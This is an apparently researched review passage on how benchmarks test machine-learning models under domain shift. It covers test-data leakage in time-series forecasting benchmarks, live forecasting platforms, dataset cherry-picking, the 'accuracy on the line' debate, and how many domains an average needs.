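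A third claim is that a model with broad pretraining will cope with whatever domain comes next. Neither the rendition experiments nor good scores on familiar domains can establish that. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for it in *LAION-C*. An older benchmark tests models on images with blur, noise and similar damage, which are now common in web data. They replaced these with six artificial distortions that they expected to be rare on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from tiles that are small pictures, or cutting it into bent vertical lines. The new images had an FID distance of about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for the older benchmark.

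The study tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who had two and a half seconds to look at each picture. The models did much worse on average than on the older benchmark and their scores varied more, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers. Training-data coverage alone does not easily explain this result. The objects were familiar, though, because the pictures came from ImageNet and the task had only 16 broad classes, such as dog and boat. The test shows that good models can handle unusual distortions in images of familiar objects.

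The evidence against the third claim comes from domains that the web covers poorly. Frozen CLIP did badly on wildlife photographs and on actions filmed in kitchens, and it could not take motor vibrations as input. Teterwak and colleagues expect that pretrained models will always fail on some specialised data, so they still consider better fine-tuning methods worth developing.

Coverage also requires someone to know the domain in advance and have examples of it. That was easy for drawings because the web has many of them. A hospital that buys a new type of scanner may find no public images from it, and its staff still need to know how well a model works on a domain that is actually new.

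## How do forecasting benchmarks keep their test series unseen?

As with CLIP, a pretrained forecaster's test data may be in its pretraining data, because both come from public time series. The model can also gain information about the test period from other series that cover the same weeks. But new values arrive every day, so researchers can test a model on values that did not exist when it was trained.

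### Holding out by time and by series

A developer with daily sales for 100 shops from 2018 to 2025 can hold out test data by time or by series. Holding out by time means training on all 100 shops up to the end of 2024 and testing on the same shops in 2025, which measures how well the model extends series whose past it trained on. Holding out by series means training on 80 shops and testing on the other 20, which measures how well the model forecasts shops that supplied no training data. But if the 80 training records run to the end of 2025, they include the effects of whatever affected every shop that year, such as a wet summer.

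The developer can hold out both shops and time by training on 80 shops up to the end of 2024 and forecasting the other 20 in 2025. This is closest to forecasting for a new customer, because the model was not trained on the shop or the period being forecast.

| | Test dates overlap the training data | Test dates come after the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Same series | No valid test, because the training data contain the answers | Holding out by time |
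| New series | Holding out by series | Holding out by both |

Researchers have usually tested fitted forecasters on dates later than those used for fitting. They often use rolling windows, moving the cut-off date forward several times and averaging the errors so that the result does not depend on one moment. They mostly test pretrained forecasters on held-out series, with a single cut-off date for each. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) describes rolling windows over many held-out series as the best current practice, but reports that few benchmarks use them. Even with this design, test dates can overlap with training dates unless every window falls after the last date in the training data.

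### One dataset, several roles

Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 pretrained forecasters presented at leading machine-learning venues up to January 2026. They identified 401 datasets and recorded whether each model's developers had used them for pretraining, for fine-tuning with a later part kept for testing, or only as a zero-shot test. Only 6 percent, about 24 datasets, had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models, so only those could support a zero-shot comparison of all 22. Use by one model was enough to rule out a dataset, so the figure does not mean that 94 percent of any particular model's tests were contaminated.

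Some models are pretrained on the Australian Electricity Demand dataset, from the public Monash collection, while others are tested on it. Lag-Llama and Timer, two of the 22 models, were pretrained on it. Moirai was trained on one part and tested on another, and Chronos and TimesFM were tested on it zero-shot. Each choice is reasonable within its own paper, but a ranking of all five models on this dataset would compare models that were trained on it with models that were not.

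Overlap is also hard to find. The Monash collection includes a subset of the same electricity data under another name, with every value divided by 1,000. A search for matching names or values would miss it, but the division makes almost no difference to a model like Chronos, which rescales each series before forecasting. Matching names can also suggest overlap where there is none. Two collections contain a dataset of ride-hailing trips with the same name, year and cited source, but one covers Uber and the other Lyft.

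Resampling, which changes how often a series has a value, also hides overlap. GIFT-Eval tests models on solar power in Alabama at intervals of ten minutes, an hour, a day and a week. The pretraining data for Chronos include solar power from every US state, at intervals of five minutes and an hour. Adding up five-minute readings gives the ten-minute and daily ones, so two files may share no values and still record the same days of solar power. The developers of two later models, TiRex and Toto, excluded the Alabama data as a precaution. TiRex's developers noted that it was hard to check whether the versions matched.

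Meyer and colleagues list documented cases in which overlap improved test scores by more than 50 percent. They add that such effects have been measured only in isolated cases, so nobody knows how much overlap inflates a typical score.

### Leakage through a related series

Overlap of this kind is direct leakage, the forecasting counterpart of sample contamination. Indirect leakage can occur when the training data includes only a related series from the same period. Suppose a developer trains a model on the DAX, the German stock index, through the end of 2020, then uses it to forecast the S&P 500, the American index, from the start of 2020. The model never trained on the S&P 500, but the two indices had similar histories and fell together when COVID-19 spread, so it can use the crash it learned from the German index to predict the American one.

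Meyer and colleagues tested this with a small transformer, in four steps:

1. They assembled 484 training series, of which seven were stock indices from other countries or other American indices. The S&P 500 was not among them.
2. They made two versions of the training set. The stock indices ended in December 2019 in one and in December 2020 in the other.
3. They trained the network from random weights on each version, ten times with different random seeds.
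4. They compared the forecasts of the S&P 500 for 2020.

Up to 1 May, the version with the later data had an average error of about 190 index points, 12 percent less than the other version's 217. It did better in eight of the ten runs. After 1 May the errors were almost identical, at 108.3 and 108.7, which suggests that the gain came from the crash and not from more training data. The seven indices supplied less than 1 percent of the training values.

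This result comes from one event and one small network. Meyer and colleagues expect larger models to be more susceptible, but they did not test any. They also describe a stronger result by Rodrigo and Ortiz, who forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro with a model trained on other transport in the city. When the training data for buses, roads and trains continued through the test period, the error was 43 percent lower than when the data stopped before it. Nearly every training series was closely related to the metro, so this is close to a best case for leakage.

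Whether this is leakage or legitimate transfer depends on what a forecaster could have known on the date of the forecast. Nobody knew the DAX's March 2020 values at the beginning of January, so a forecast made then that benefits from them uses information from the future. A model trained on stock indices up to 2019 could have learned from the 2008 crisis that indices tend to fall together, which is the kind of transfer pretraining is meant to provide. A forecaster working on 10 March 2020 could also have given the model the DAX up to that day as an extra input.

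The same data can therefore be leakage in one task and valid evidence in another. If Madrid loses a week of metro records, an analyst can fairly estimate them from that week's bus records, which already exist. An analyst forecasting next week's metro traffic has no bus records for that week yet. A benchmark that lets a model benefit from the forecast period's bus records overstates the accuracy a user will get.

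Like Chen and Wang, Meyer and colleagues want test values to be later than the training data. Meyer and colleagues set the cutoff at the latest training date of any model in the comparison. Withholding particular series is not enough, because any other series from the test period in the training data might be related to the test series.

### Rules for public test data

GIFT-Eval and fev-bench both use public historical data, so they need rules about what a zero-shot model may have trained on. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) includes a separate pretraining corpus of 88 datasets and about 230 billion data points, chosen to avoid leaking the test data. Each of the 23 test datasets is also split by time, with the last 10 percent for testing and the rest for training the fitted models.

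Pretraining only on the corpus avoids direct leakage, but developers don't have to use it, and many want more varied data. Meyer and colleagues consider restrictions on training data counterproductive and impossible to enforce. Separate datasets can also cover the same dates, so the corpus alone does not prevent indirect leakage.

Since August 2025, the GIFT-Eval leaderboard has had a column for test data leakage and a stricter rule for its "zero-shot" tag. To earn the tag, a model must not have trained on the test data or on the benchmark's training split. The column covers holding out by time, and the tag also requires holding out by series. A model pretrained on the first 90 percent of a test series has no test data leakage, since the last 10 percent was new to it, but it isn't zero-shot, because it trained on part of that series.

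Shchur and colleagues went further with fev-bench by replacing the affected results. Developers must state, for each task, whether their model trained on any part of the dataset at the same frequency. If it did, fev-bench replaces the model's result on that task with the score of Chronos-Bolt, the strongest fully zero-shot model of its kind when the benchmark came out. This keeps all models compared on the same tasks, without dropping a task from the benchmark whenever a new model has trained on its dataset.

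The rule affects some models much more than others. Developers reported overlap on 28 percent of tasks for Moirai-2.0, 10 percent for TimesFM-2.5 and none for Chronos-2, so more than a quarter of Moirai-2.0's results come from Chronos-Bolt. When Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and the ten tasks with reported overlap for any other model, the ranking of the remaining models did not change.

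Replacing a model's score on a task with Chronos-Bolt's lowers it if the model would have beaten Chronos-Bolt and raises it if the model would have lost. This gives developers of strong models a reason not to train on the test datasets, as intended, but also a reason not to report it if they did.

The two groups disagree about resampled data. Under fev-bench's rule, a model trained on hourly electricity demand still counts as zero-shot on daily demand from the same source. Meyer and colleagues would call this indirect leakage, because the two series rise and fall together. Their argument is convincing when the dates overlap, since the hourly data then determine the daily values.

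Both benchmarks rely on developers' own reports. Shchur and colleagues argue that this is the only practical option for a public benchmark, because nobody can yet reliably detect which data a model was trained on. But honest developers can make mistakes. Meyer and colleagues found that a dataset of hourly road traffic appears to be in both TimesFM's pretraining data and the benchmark its developers used to test it.

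### Artificial training data and unpublished tests

Developers can keep test series out of pretraining by using artificial data. TabPFN was trained on artificial tables, and its time-series version has no reported overlap with fev-bench. Artificial series don't record real events, so pretraining on them cannot reveal a crash or heatwave that affects the test series. Developers could still tune the data generator until the model does well on a public benchmark, which would let the test data influence the model.

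Many forecasting models also use real data, which may overlap with the test series. Le Naour and colleagues used 31 real datasets for TS-ICL, so anyone testing it still has to check those datasets for overlap.

Keeping test sets unpublished avoids relying on what developers report about their training data. In forecasting competitions such as the M series or those on Kaggle, the organisers keep the outcomes private until the contest ends. This prevents direct leakage, but if the private values cover past dates, a related public series can still leak information about them. Shchur and colleagues point out that organisers also have to limit the number of submissions, and that researchers cannot examine the series on which their model failed. The protection ends once the data are published. The M5 competition data, for example, are now public and included in fev-bench.

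### Testing on values that do not yet exist

The most direct way to satisfy Meyer and colleagues' rule is to test on values from after the models' release. Researchers do this either live or after the outcomes are known. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (November 2026) uses both methods to test 96-hour forecasts of carbon dioxide emissions from electricity generation in nine Nordic market zones. Its test set covers hours after the models' release, but the paper notes that this is not a live evaluation because the forecasts were made after the outcomes were known. It also has a separate live log of forecasts, which a scheduled program makes a few hours after midnight each day, while most of the 96 hours are still to come.

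The difference matters because only live forecasts rule out tuning on the outcomes.

*TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform that enforces live forecasting on 186 energy series from Europe and the United States. At a fixed time each day, the platform releases the latest history of a group of series. Forecasts are due before the next value, which leaves about 15 minutes for series updated every 15 minutes. The platform rejects late entries and scores the rest when the outcomes arrive. Neither kind of leakage is possible, because no data from the test period exist when participants submit their forecasts.

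*Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026), another live benchmark, tracks activity on 400 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, such as new stars and reported issues. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), also live, collects 17 datasets in 11 fields, including weather, river levels and share bikes, and scores each model only on values released after the model joined the benchmark. Its first results cover the ten datasets that arrived without interruption.

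| Benchmark | Period of the first results | Best on point forecasts | Best on quantile forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TS-Arena* | 2025 | Chronos-2 | Not scored |
| *Impermanent* | Up to 12 February 2026 | TimesFM-2.5 | TimesFM-2.5 |
| *LiveHouse-TS* | About a month in mid-2026 | TimesFM-2.5 | Moirai-2.0 |

Pretrained models took the top places in all three benchmarks, ahead of simple rules and the statistical methods that two of them included. The order among the leaders is much less certain. In *TS-Arena*, the confidence intervals of the top models overlap. Its 2025 results also come from a backtest, in which the platform's operators replayed past data but entered each model only from its release date. *Impermanent*'s first monthly forecast date is 1 October 2025, more than two weeks before Chronos-2 came out, so its early results probably include some forecasts made after the fact.

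Chronos-2 ranks first on quantile forecasts on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and another static benchmark, among the models they share with *LiveHouse-TS*. Surprisingly, when *LiveHouse-TS* tested the models on live data, Moirai-2.0 and Toto ranked highest, and Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 fell to the bottom. Wen and colleagues conclude that the last two cope poorly with changing data.

There are reasons to doubt this explanation. In four weekly rankings in the same paper, also for quantile forecasts, the lead changed among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN. TimesFM-2.5 was the best model on point forecasts but ranked below a simple statistical method on quantile forecasts. Toto ranked second on quantile forecasts but last of the 12 methods on one measure of point accuracy. Such differences can come from how a benchmark collects quantiles. *LiveHouse-TS*, like GIFT-Eval, uses a model's point forecast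 for every quantile if the model returns only a point forecast. A month of results from ten datasets is also too little to establish a reliable ranking.

A separate test on 2026 data did not reproduce the reversal either. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested six pretrained models and seven other methods on seven groups of series. Every forecast started on 1 January 2026, which they say was after all six models had been released. Moirai-2.0 did not have the lowest quantile error in any group, and TimesFM and Chronos-2 led in most.

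Live evaluation is too slow for everyday development because researchers may have to wait months for enough outcomes. It also keeps only the test values unseen. A model may have trained on years of earlier data from the same series, so live evaluation holds out data by time but not necessarily by series or domain.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found signs that pretraining on data from the same source as the test series can affect results. Wikipedia page views dominate TimesFM's pretraining data, which run to late 2023, and three of the seven test groups were Wikipedia page views from 2026. Pretrained models had their largest advantage over classical methods in one of these three groups. To check whether Wikipedia series are simply easy for all pretrained models, they ranked the six pretrained models against each other on every series. On average, the TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better than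 the Chronos models on the Wikipedia series, but only 0.09 places better on the others.

The effect is small, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi call it an association, since TimesFM could be better at forecasting Wikipedia page views for another reason. But memorised answers cannot explain the effect, because the test values could not have been in any training set. *LiveHouse-TS* also includes Wikipedia page views, and a live test on those has the same limitation. Moghadasi and Ghaderi want benchmarks to hold out whole domains as well as dates. Designers could do that only if developers disclosed what their pretraining data contain, and most give only a summary.

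## How do the choice and variety of domains change the result?

Holding out a whole domain, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend, keeps the test data new to the model. The choice of held-out domains can still change the result, because a model that does well on four domains may do badly on another four. The training domains also matter, because their number and variety affect what the model learns about unfamiliar domains.

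### Choosing the datasets that suit a method

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024), Roque, Soares and colleagues measured how much the choice of datasets can change the ranking of forecasting methods. They ran seven classical methods, such as exponential smoothing, and six neural networks on 13 public datasets, including tourism figures, road traffic and shop sales. For each method, they looked for the combination of datasets on which it ranked highest.

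Papers that introduce a forecasting method typically use three to six datasets. By choosing four of 13 datasets, Roque and colleagues could present 6 of 13 methods (46 percent) as the best and 10 (77 percent) as one of the top three. There are 715 ways to choose the four, and a method needs to come first in only one of them to be presented as the best. With three datasets, the shares rose to 54 and 92 percent. With six, 77 percent of the methods could still reach the top three, although the risk of naming the wrong method as best was about 40 percent lower than with three.

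The choice of datasets affects some methods' rankings more than those of others. Exponential smoothing and NHITS, a neural network, had the best median rank over all the datasets, but NHITS fell to tenth place on some. Informer, a transformer, and TCN, a convolutional network, ranked anywhere from first to last. Informer still ranked first on at least one selection of five datasets, and TCN on at least one selection of six.

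These figures are upper limits, because they come from a search for the most favourable combination. They don't measure how often researchers choose such a combination. Roque and colleagues also count accidental selection as cherry-picking, and a reader usually can't tell it from deliberate selection.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a large public collection for classifying time series, shows how the choice of datasets can make a useless method look good. The method discards the first quarter of every series and compares the rest by straight-line distance. It had no merit on the full archive but clearly beat the baseline on 20 selected datasets. A subset is fair if researchers choose it before they compute any results, but outsiders can rarely check that. Benchmarks with a fixed list of tasks, such as GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, prevent whoever proposes a method from choosing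 the tasks.

### Accuracy on the line

Several large studies of image and text classifiers found that a developer with no target data can usually tell from accuracy on the source domains which model will do best elsewhere. In 2021 John Miller and co-workers plotted many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data. The points fell close to a rising line, so researchers call the pattern "accuracy on the line".

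The line is straight only after rescaling. The definition uses Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 50 percent into 0, 84 percent into 1 and 97.7 percent into 2. Accuracy on the line holds if, for some slope a and a small tolerance ε, every model satisfies:

| Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) − a · Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) | ≤ ε

If a is 2, a model with 84 percent accuracy on the source has about 69 percent on the target, and a model with 97.7 percent on the source has about 84 percent on the target. Both lose a lot of accuracy, but the better model stays ahead.

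Many researchers took this as good news about spurious correlations, patterns that help a model on its training data and mislead it elsewhere. If most training pictures of cows show grass and most of camels show sand, a classifier can score well by relying on the ground. The classifiers that rely most on the ground should then do best on the source and worst on pictures of cows on a beach. A rising line suggests that this seldom happens.

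Florian Wenzel and co-workers later fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on a wide range of datasets. Target accuracy rose linearly with source accuracy only for some pairs of domains, such as clip art and sketches in DomainNet. For other pairs, models with similar source accuracy differed widely in target accuracy, or no model did well on the target. The researchers found no pair where target accuracy tended to fall as source accuracy rose, and wrote that they "did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness".

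### Can the benchmark detect a shortcut?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same pattern. They argue that a rising line may only mean that the shortcut still works in the target domain, in which case the benchmark cannot test whether a model relies on the shortcut.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example. A model that learned to recognise a collapsed lung had picked up an unintended cue, the chest tube that doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Suppose one classifier looks for the tube and another examines the lung, with these invented accuracies in percent:

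| Classifier | Source hospital | Target where most patients already have a tube | Target where no patient has a tube yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for the tube | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| Examines the lung | 80 | 80 | 80 |

On the first target domain, the classifier with the higher source accuracy also has the higher target accuracy, so the line of target against source accuracy rises and the classifier's shortcut looks like better generalisation. The shortcut becomes apparent only on the second target domain, where the same classifier has the lower accuracy and the line falls.

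Salaudeen and colleagues derived the conditions a shift must meet to reveal reliance on a shortcut, and proved that accuracy on the line disappears when a benchmark meets them. They examined datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real use, such as satellite images and tissue slides. Most of these datasets still showed accuracy on the line. They recommend tests built around events that break old associations, such as a pandemic.

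This offers another explanation for the strength of ERM in DomainBed. If shortcuts learned on the source domains also work on the target, a method that removes them discards useful information. The explanation also fits the exception, Colored MNIST, where the relation between colour and label reverses and IRM gained most.

The criticism covers only one use of these benchmarks. A test on sketches can show whether a classifier recognises line drawings, even if it can't show whether the classifier uses the background. A lack of correlation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy is also weak evidence that a benchmark is a good test, because the shift may be so severe that every model fails.

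### Subsets where the relation reverses

A target domain can also contain both situations at once, with shortcuts that work for most examples and fail for the rest. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to look for such subsets:

1. They trained a large, varied set of models on the source domains, with different architectures, starting weights and hyperparameters, and measured each model's source accuracy.
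2. They recorded which target examples each model classified correctly.
3. They fixed the size of a subset and searched for the target examples that made the correlation between source accuracy and accuracy on the subset as low as possible. Trying every combination would take too long, so they gave each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights gradually.
4. They checked the correlation on models that had played no part in the search.

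The clearest reversal was in chest X-rays, where the models had to detect whether an image showed any abnormality. The models were trained on four collections and tested on a fifth, the target. Across all 71,433 target images, source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. On a selected subset of 55,000 of those images (77 percent), the correlation was −0.60, so models that were more accurate on the source tended to be less accurate on the subset.

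The table gives the largest subset found for each dataset with a correlation below −0.3.

| Dataset | Target examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17 (tumour tissue), hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
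| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Several checks suggest that the subsets aren't just an artefact of the search. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so difficulty or wrong labels can't explain a negative one. The negative correlation weakened but remained when the search used one family of networks and the check used another. The X-ray subset also had a higher share of patients with certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs than the whole collection.

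In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said that the best average model "could be the worst model" for 6 to 75 percent of the new data. The correlations support a weaker claim: models with higher source accuracy tend to have lower accuracy on these subsets, but the top model need not be the worst on them.

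OODSelect also chooses examples by their test results, as a cherry-picker chooses datasets. Checking the chosen examples on new models rules out a pattern peculiar to the models used to choose them, but doesn't establish that any hospital would receive mainly such patients. Salaudeen and colleagues write in their preprint that the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of mixing different examples, and in their NeurIPS abstract that it "can be". The milder wording fits the PACS results better, since the relation reversed for only 6 percent of the sketches.

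In frozen models that classify images from text descriptions, accuracy on the source data and on the selected subsets rose together, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17, so the reversal did not appear. The researchers don't take this as a sign of robustness, because the source data were not the frozen models' training data. The two sets may have been equally new to the models, or equally familiar from public copies.

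### Is the correlation good news after all?

Those who read the line as good news can reply to OODSelect that a correlation holding over the whole target domain is not spurious, because a model that uses it is right more often. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute this argument to Wenzel and co-workers. On this view, a hospital that must choose one model for all its patients should choose the one with the highest overall accuracy.

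OODSelect argues that a harmful association can persist because it is common. If records from many places link an occupation with one gender, a benchmark built from them will contain that link in both its source and target data. A recommendation system that relies on the link will score well on both and still treat some people wrongly.

Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, think that earlier studies missed cases where performance on new domains falls as performance on the training domains rises, because they compared too narrow a range of models. Their main test used Camelyon17, in which a model looks for tumours in tissue slides and the target is a hospital absent from training. They took ten copies of one network that differed only in the random starting point of their pretraining, and retrained the last layer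 of each for one to ten passes through the data, with ten random seeds. This produced 1,000 models.

Within almost every copy, more training passes raised accuracy on the source hospitals and lowered it on the target hospital. The decline was obvious in another 24,000 models, which were trained to rely on different features from one another. It disappeared when the researchers plotted all ten copies on one graph and kept only the models trained for ten passes. The graph then showed the vertical line that Wenzel and co-workers had reported for some datasets, where models have similar source accuracy but very different target accuracy.

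They also found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets. This is unsurprising for one of the four, Waterbirds, because it is an artificial dataset that reverses the link between birds and backgrounds in the test data. The result for Camelyon17 is more informative because its shift comes from real hospitals.

Accuracy on the line is therefore useful for choosing among ordinary models when the target's mixture of cases is similar to those already studied, but it is poor evidence that the chosen model avoids shortcuts. Where target accuracy falls as source accuracy rises, selecting by source validation picks the wrong model, and more source data won't correct that.

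### CLIP on 33 target datasets

Most of these studies take their source and target from the same benchmark, which can make the shift look larger than it is. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Ha Min Son and co-workers estimated how unusual the images of each domain would look to a model that had learned another domain. The domains clustered by benchmark, and two styles from the same benchmark were often more alike than the same style in two benchmarks.

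The team therefore fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet alone and tested it on 33 other datasets, several of them variants of ImageNet. They measured each dataset's distance from ImageNet as the average of an image score and a text score. The image score measures how unusual the pictures look compared with ImageNet's. The text score is the probability CLIP gives to class names found only in the new dataset when it chooses among the names from both.

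Fine-tuning helped on datasets close to ImageNet, but it helped less, or did harm, as the distance grew (the correlation between distance and the gain over frozen CLIP was −0.76). On the most distant datasets, every method that retrained the whole network scored below frozen CLIP, while methods that adjust only a few added weights gained one or two points.

Of the two parts of the distance, the text score alone had a correlation of −0.61 with the gain, and the image score alone only −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero with 33 datasets. Unfamiliar class names predicted the failure of fine-tuning far better than unfamiliar-looking images did. The result is at least as much about new tasks as about new domains in the sense of PACS, where the classes stay the same.

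The team also tried to make domains unseen again by having CLIP unlearn them. They trained a small classifier to tell DomainNet's images from random noise, and used the reversed gradient from DANN to train CLIP to make the two indistinguishable. At the same time, they trained CLIP on 595,000 ordinary captioned images so that it would keep its general knowledge. A control model was trained on only the captioned images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

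| Test data | Original CLIP | Control | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 datasets, average | 51.1 | 49.7 | 45.5 |
| DomainNet, clip art | 64.3 | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| DomainNet, sketches | 57.9 | 57.2 | 45.5 |
| DomainNet, photographs | 80.5 | 80.7 | 73.3 |
| DomainNet, quick doodles | 12.1 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3 | 31.5 | 30.7 |

The average over 33 datasets, which exclude DomainNet, fell by 5.6 points, of which the control accounts for 1.4 and the unlearning for 4.2. The unlearning was imprecise, since the score on DomainNet's photographs fell by 7 points although CLIP's training data are full of photographs. The score on ImageNet-Sketch fell by less than one point compared with the control, while the score on DomainNet's own sketches fell by almost 12. The unlearning seems to have reduced CLIP's performance on DomainNet more than its ability to recognise drawings, so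 it is a weaker test than retraining without any renditions.

CLIP-DCA, the team's own fine-tuning method, uses 4,096 generated images in 512 styles. It trains one part of the network to recognise style and the classifier to ignore what that part learns. Starting from the unlearned model, it averaged 52.1 percent over the 33 datasets, compared with 49.0 percent for ordinary fine-tuning on the same labelled and captioned images.

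### Domains as draws from a population

The 512 styles reflect an old idea that training on many domains teaches a model to handle new ones. The usual theory treats each domain as a random draw from a larger population of domains. If each hospital is a domain, for example, its patients are a sample from that hospital, and the hospital is itself a sample from all hospitals. The aim is a low average error over all hospitals, including those nobody has sampled.

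Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, prove a limit on that average error. With n training domains and m examples from each, the following holds for every model f in a family F, with probability at least 1 − 2δ:

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + 2R_mn(F) + 2R_n(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2mn) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

L(f) is the average error over the population of domains, from 0 to 1, and L̂(f) is the average error on the training data. The R terms measure how flexible the model family is, based on how well its models can fit random noise. R_mn and the first square root shrink as the total number of examples grows. R_n and the second square root shrink only as the number of domains grows, so adding a million images from the same three domains would not change them.

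The last term alone makes the guarantee weak for a typical benchmark. With δ at 0.05 and three training domains, as in PACS, it is about 2.4, and since an error can never exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing. With 33 domains the term is 0.71, and getting it below 0.1 takes about 1,660 domains. With 1,000 examples from each of three domains, the corresponding term for examples is only 0.07. Real models often do much better than such worst-case limits, but the comparison shows that the guarantee is limited much more by the number of domains than by the number of examples.

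The extra R_n term also means that flexible models overfit to domains more easily than to examples. Li and colleagues infer that models need stronger regularisation for new domains than for familiar ones, so they prefer leave-one-domain-out validation.

The theorem assumes that training and target domains are drawn independently from the same population. But benchmark designers choose domains for convenience or contrast, and it is unclear what population photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches would be a random sample of. A new kind of scanner may also fall outside any population that existed when the training hospitals supplied their data.

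### More domains of which kind?

The benefit of extra training domains depends on what varies among them. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, compared two kinds of variety in one experiment. They trained a small network to predict whether an AI agent would succeed, based on the agent's actions and the responses to them. The agents were language models that worked through tasks step by step with tools. The runs came from three language models on three benchmarks, which covered customer service, calls to software functions and medical diagnosis.

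The network's score was the chance that it ranked a successful run above a failed one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. All the test tasks were new, but the network received four successful and four failed runs of each one as in-context data, so the test used target data.

Training on runs from more language models improved the network's score on an unseen one. When it trained on runs from one model, it scored 0.795 on average for the other two. When it trained on two, it scored 0.835 for the third, close to the score of about 0.86 it reached for models included in training. The researchers credit the variety of models, since the tasks were the same in both cases. But two models also supplied more runs than one, and they did not hold the number of runs constant.

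On a benchmark missing from training, the network did no better than one with random weights, whether it had trained on one benchmark or two. In a smaller preliminary study, a network trained on customer service scored 0.69 on the other two benchmarks, compared with 0.74 for random weights. Training had taught it something specific to customer service. With only three benchmarks, the researchers could train on at most two, which is too few to tell whether training on 20 would have worked.

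The difference may arise because the three language models often succeed and fail in similar ways at the same task, while a medical interview and a refund request have little in common. An extra domain helps if it teaches the model to ignore the kind of difference that separates the training domains from the target.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows this more directly with coloured digits. It uses domains in which colour predicts the label with a strength of +90, +80 or −90 percent, where the minus sign means that the relation is reversed. Models trained on the first two did badly on the third. Adding a training domain of +70 percent hardly helped, because colour still predicted the label in the same direction. Adding one of −80 percent instead brought the accuracy on the worst domain much closer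 to the median, because colour no longer predicted the label consistently across the training domains.

More variety can also lower accuracy on ordinary data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests this with two language models that accept images. Both were fine-tuned on sets with a growing share of questions designed around spurious correlations, with some kinds of correlation held out for testing. As the share grew, both models became more accurate on the held-out kinds but less accurate on ordinary questions. Adding renditions to CLIP's photographs caused a similar but smaller drop.

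### How many test domains does an average need?

Test domains are a sample too, so an average over a few of them is uncertain. Suppose a model's accuracy varies from one domain to another with a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard error of the average over n independent domains, which is the typical distance between that average and the true average over all domains, is:

standard error = 12 / √n

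If a model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 points across domains, the standard error of its average accuracy is 6 points with 4 domains and about 2 with 33. A model that averages 70 percent on four domains could easily have a true average of 64 or 76. Retraining the model with new random seeds doesn't reduce this error, because the domains stay the same. Adding test images from each domain doesn't reduce it either, once there are enough to measure the accuracy there.

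Related domains count for less, because they tend to be unusually easy or unusually hard together. If the scores of any two test domains have a correlation of r, the formula becomes:

standard error = 12 · √((1 + (n − 1) · r) / n)

| Correlation between domains | 4 domains | 33 domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 8.6 |

If the correlation between domains is only 0.2, 33 domains provide about as much information as 4.5 independent ones. If it is 0.5, they provide about as much as two, and adding more would hardly help. Son and co-workers found clustering within benchmarks, which is a reason to expect some correlation, although they did not measure it in this form. Four styles from each of eight collections may be closer to eight independent domains than to 32.

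Comparing two methods is easier than estimating one method's accuracy, provided that both run on the same domains. A hard domain lowers both scores, so the difference between them varies less. If the difference has a standard deviation of 2 points across domains, its standard error over four domains is 1 point, which is still as large as most of the gains over ERM in DomainBed.

### Average or worst domain?

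A model can have a high average score and still fail in one domain, so WILDS scores some of its datasets by performance on the worst group. In CivilComments, where a model marks online comments as toxic or harmless, the groups depend on which religion, gender or race a comment mentions. If a filter is right on 95 percent of 900 comments that mention none of these and 60 percent of 100 that do, its average accuracy is 91.5 percent, but it may still delete many harmless comments from people who write about their religion.

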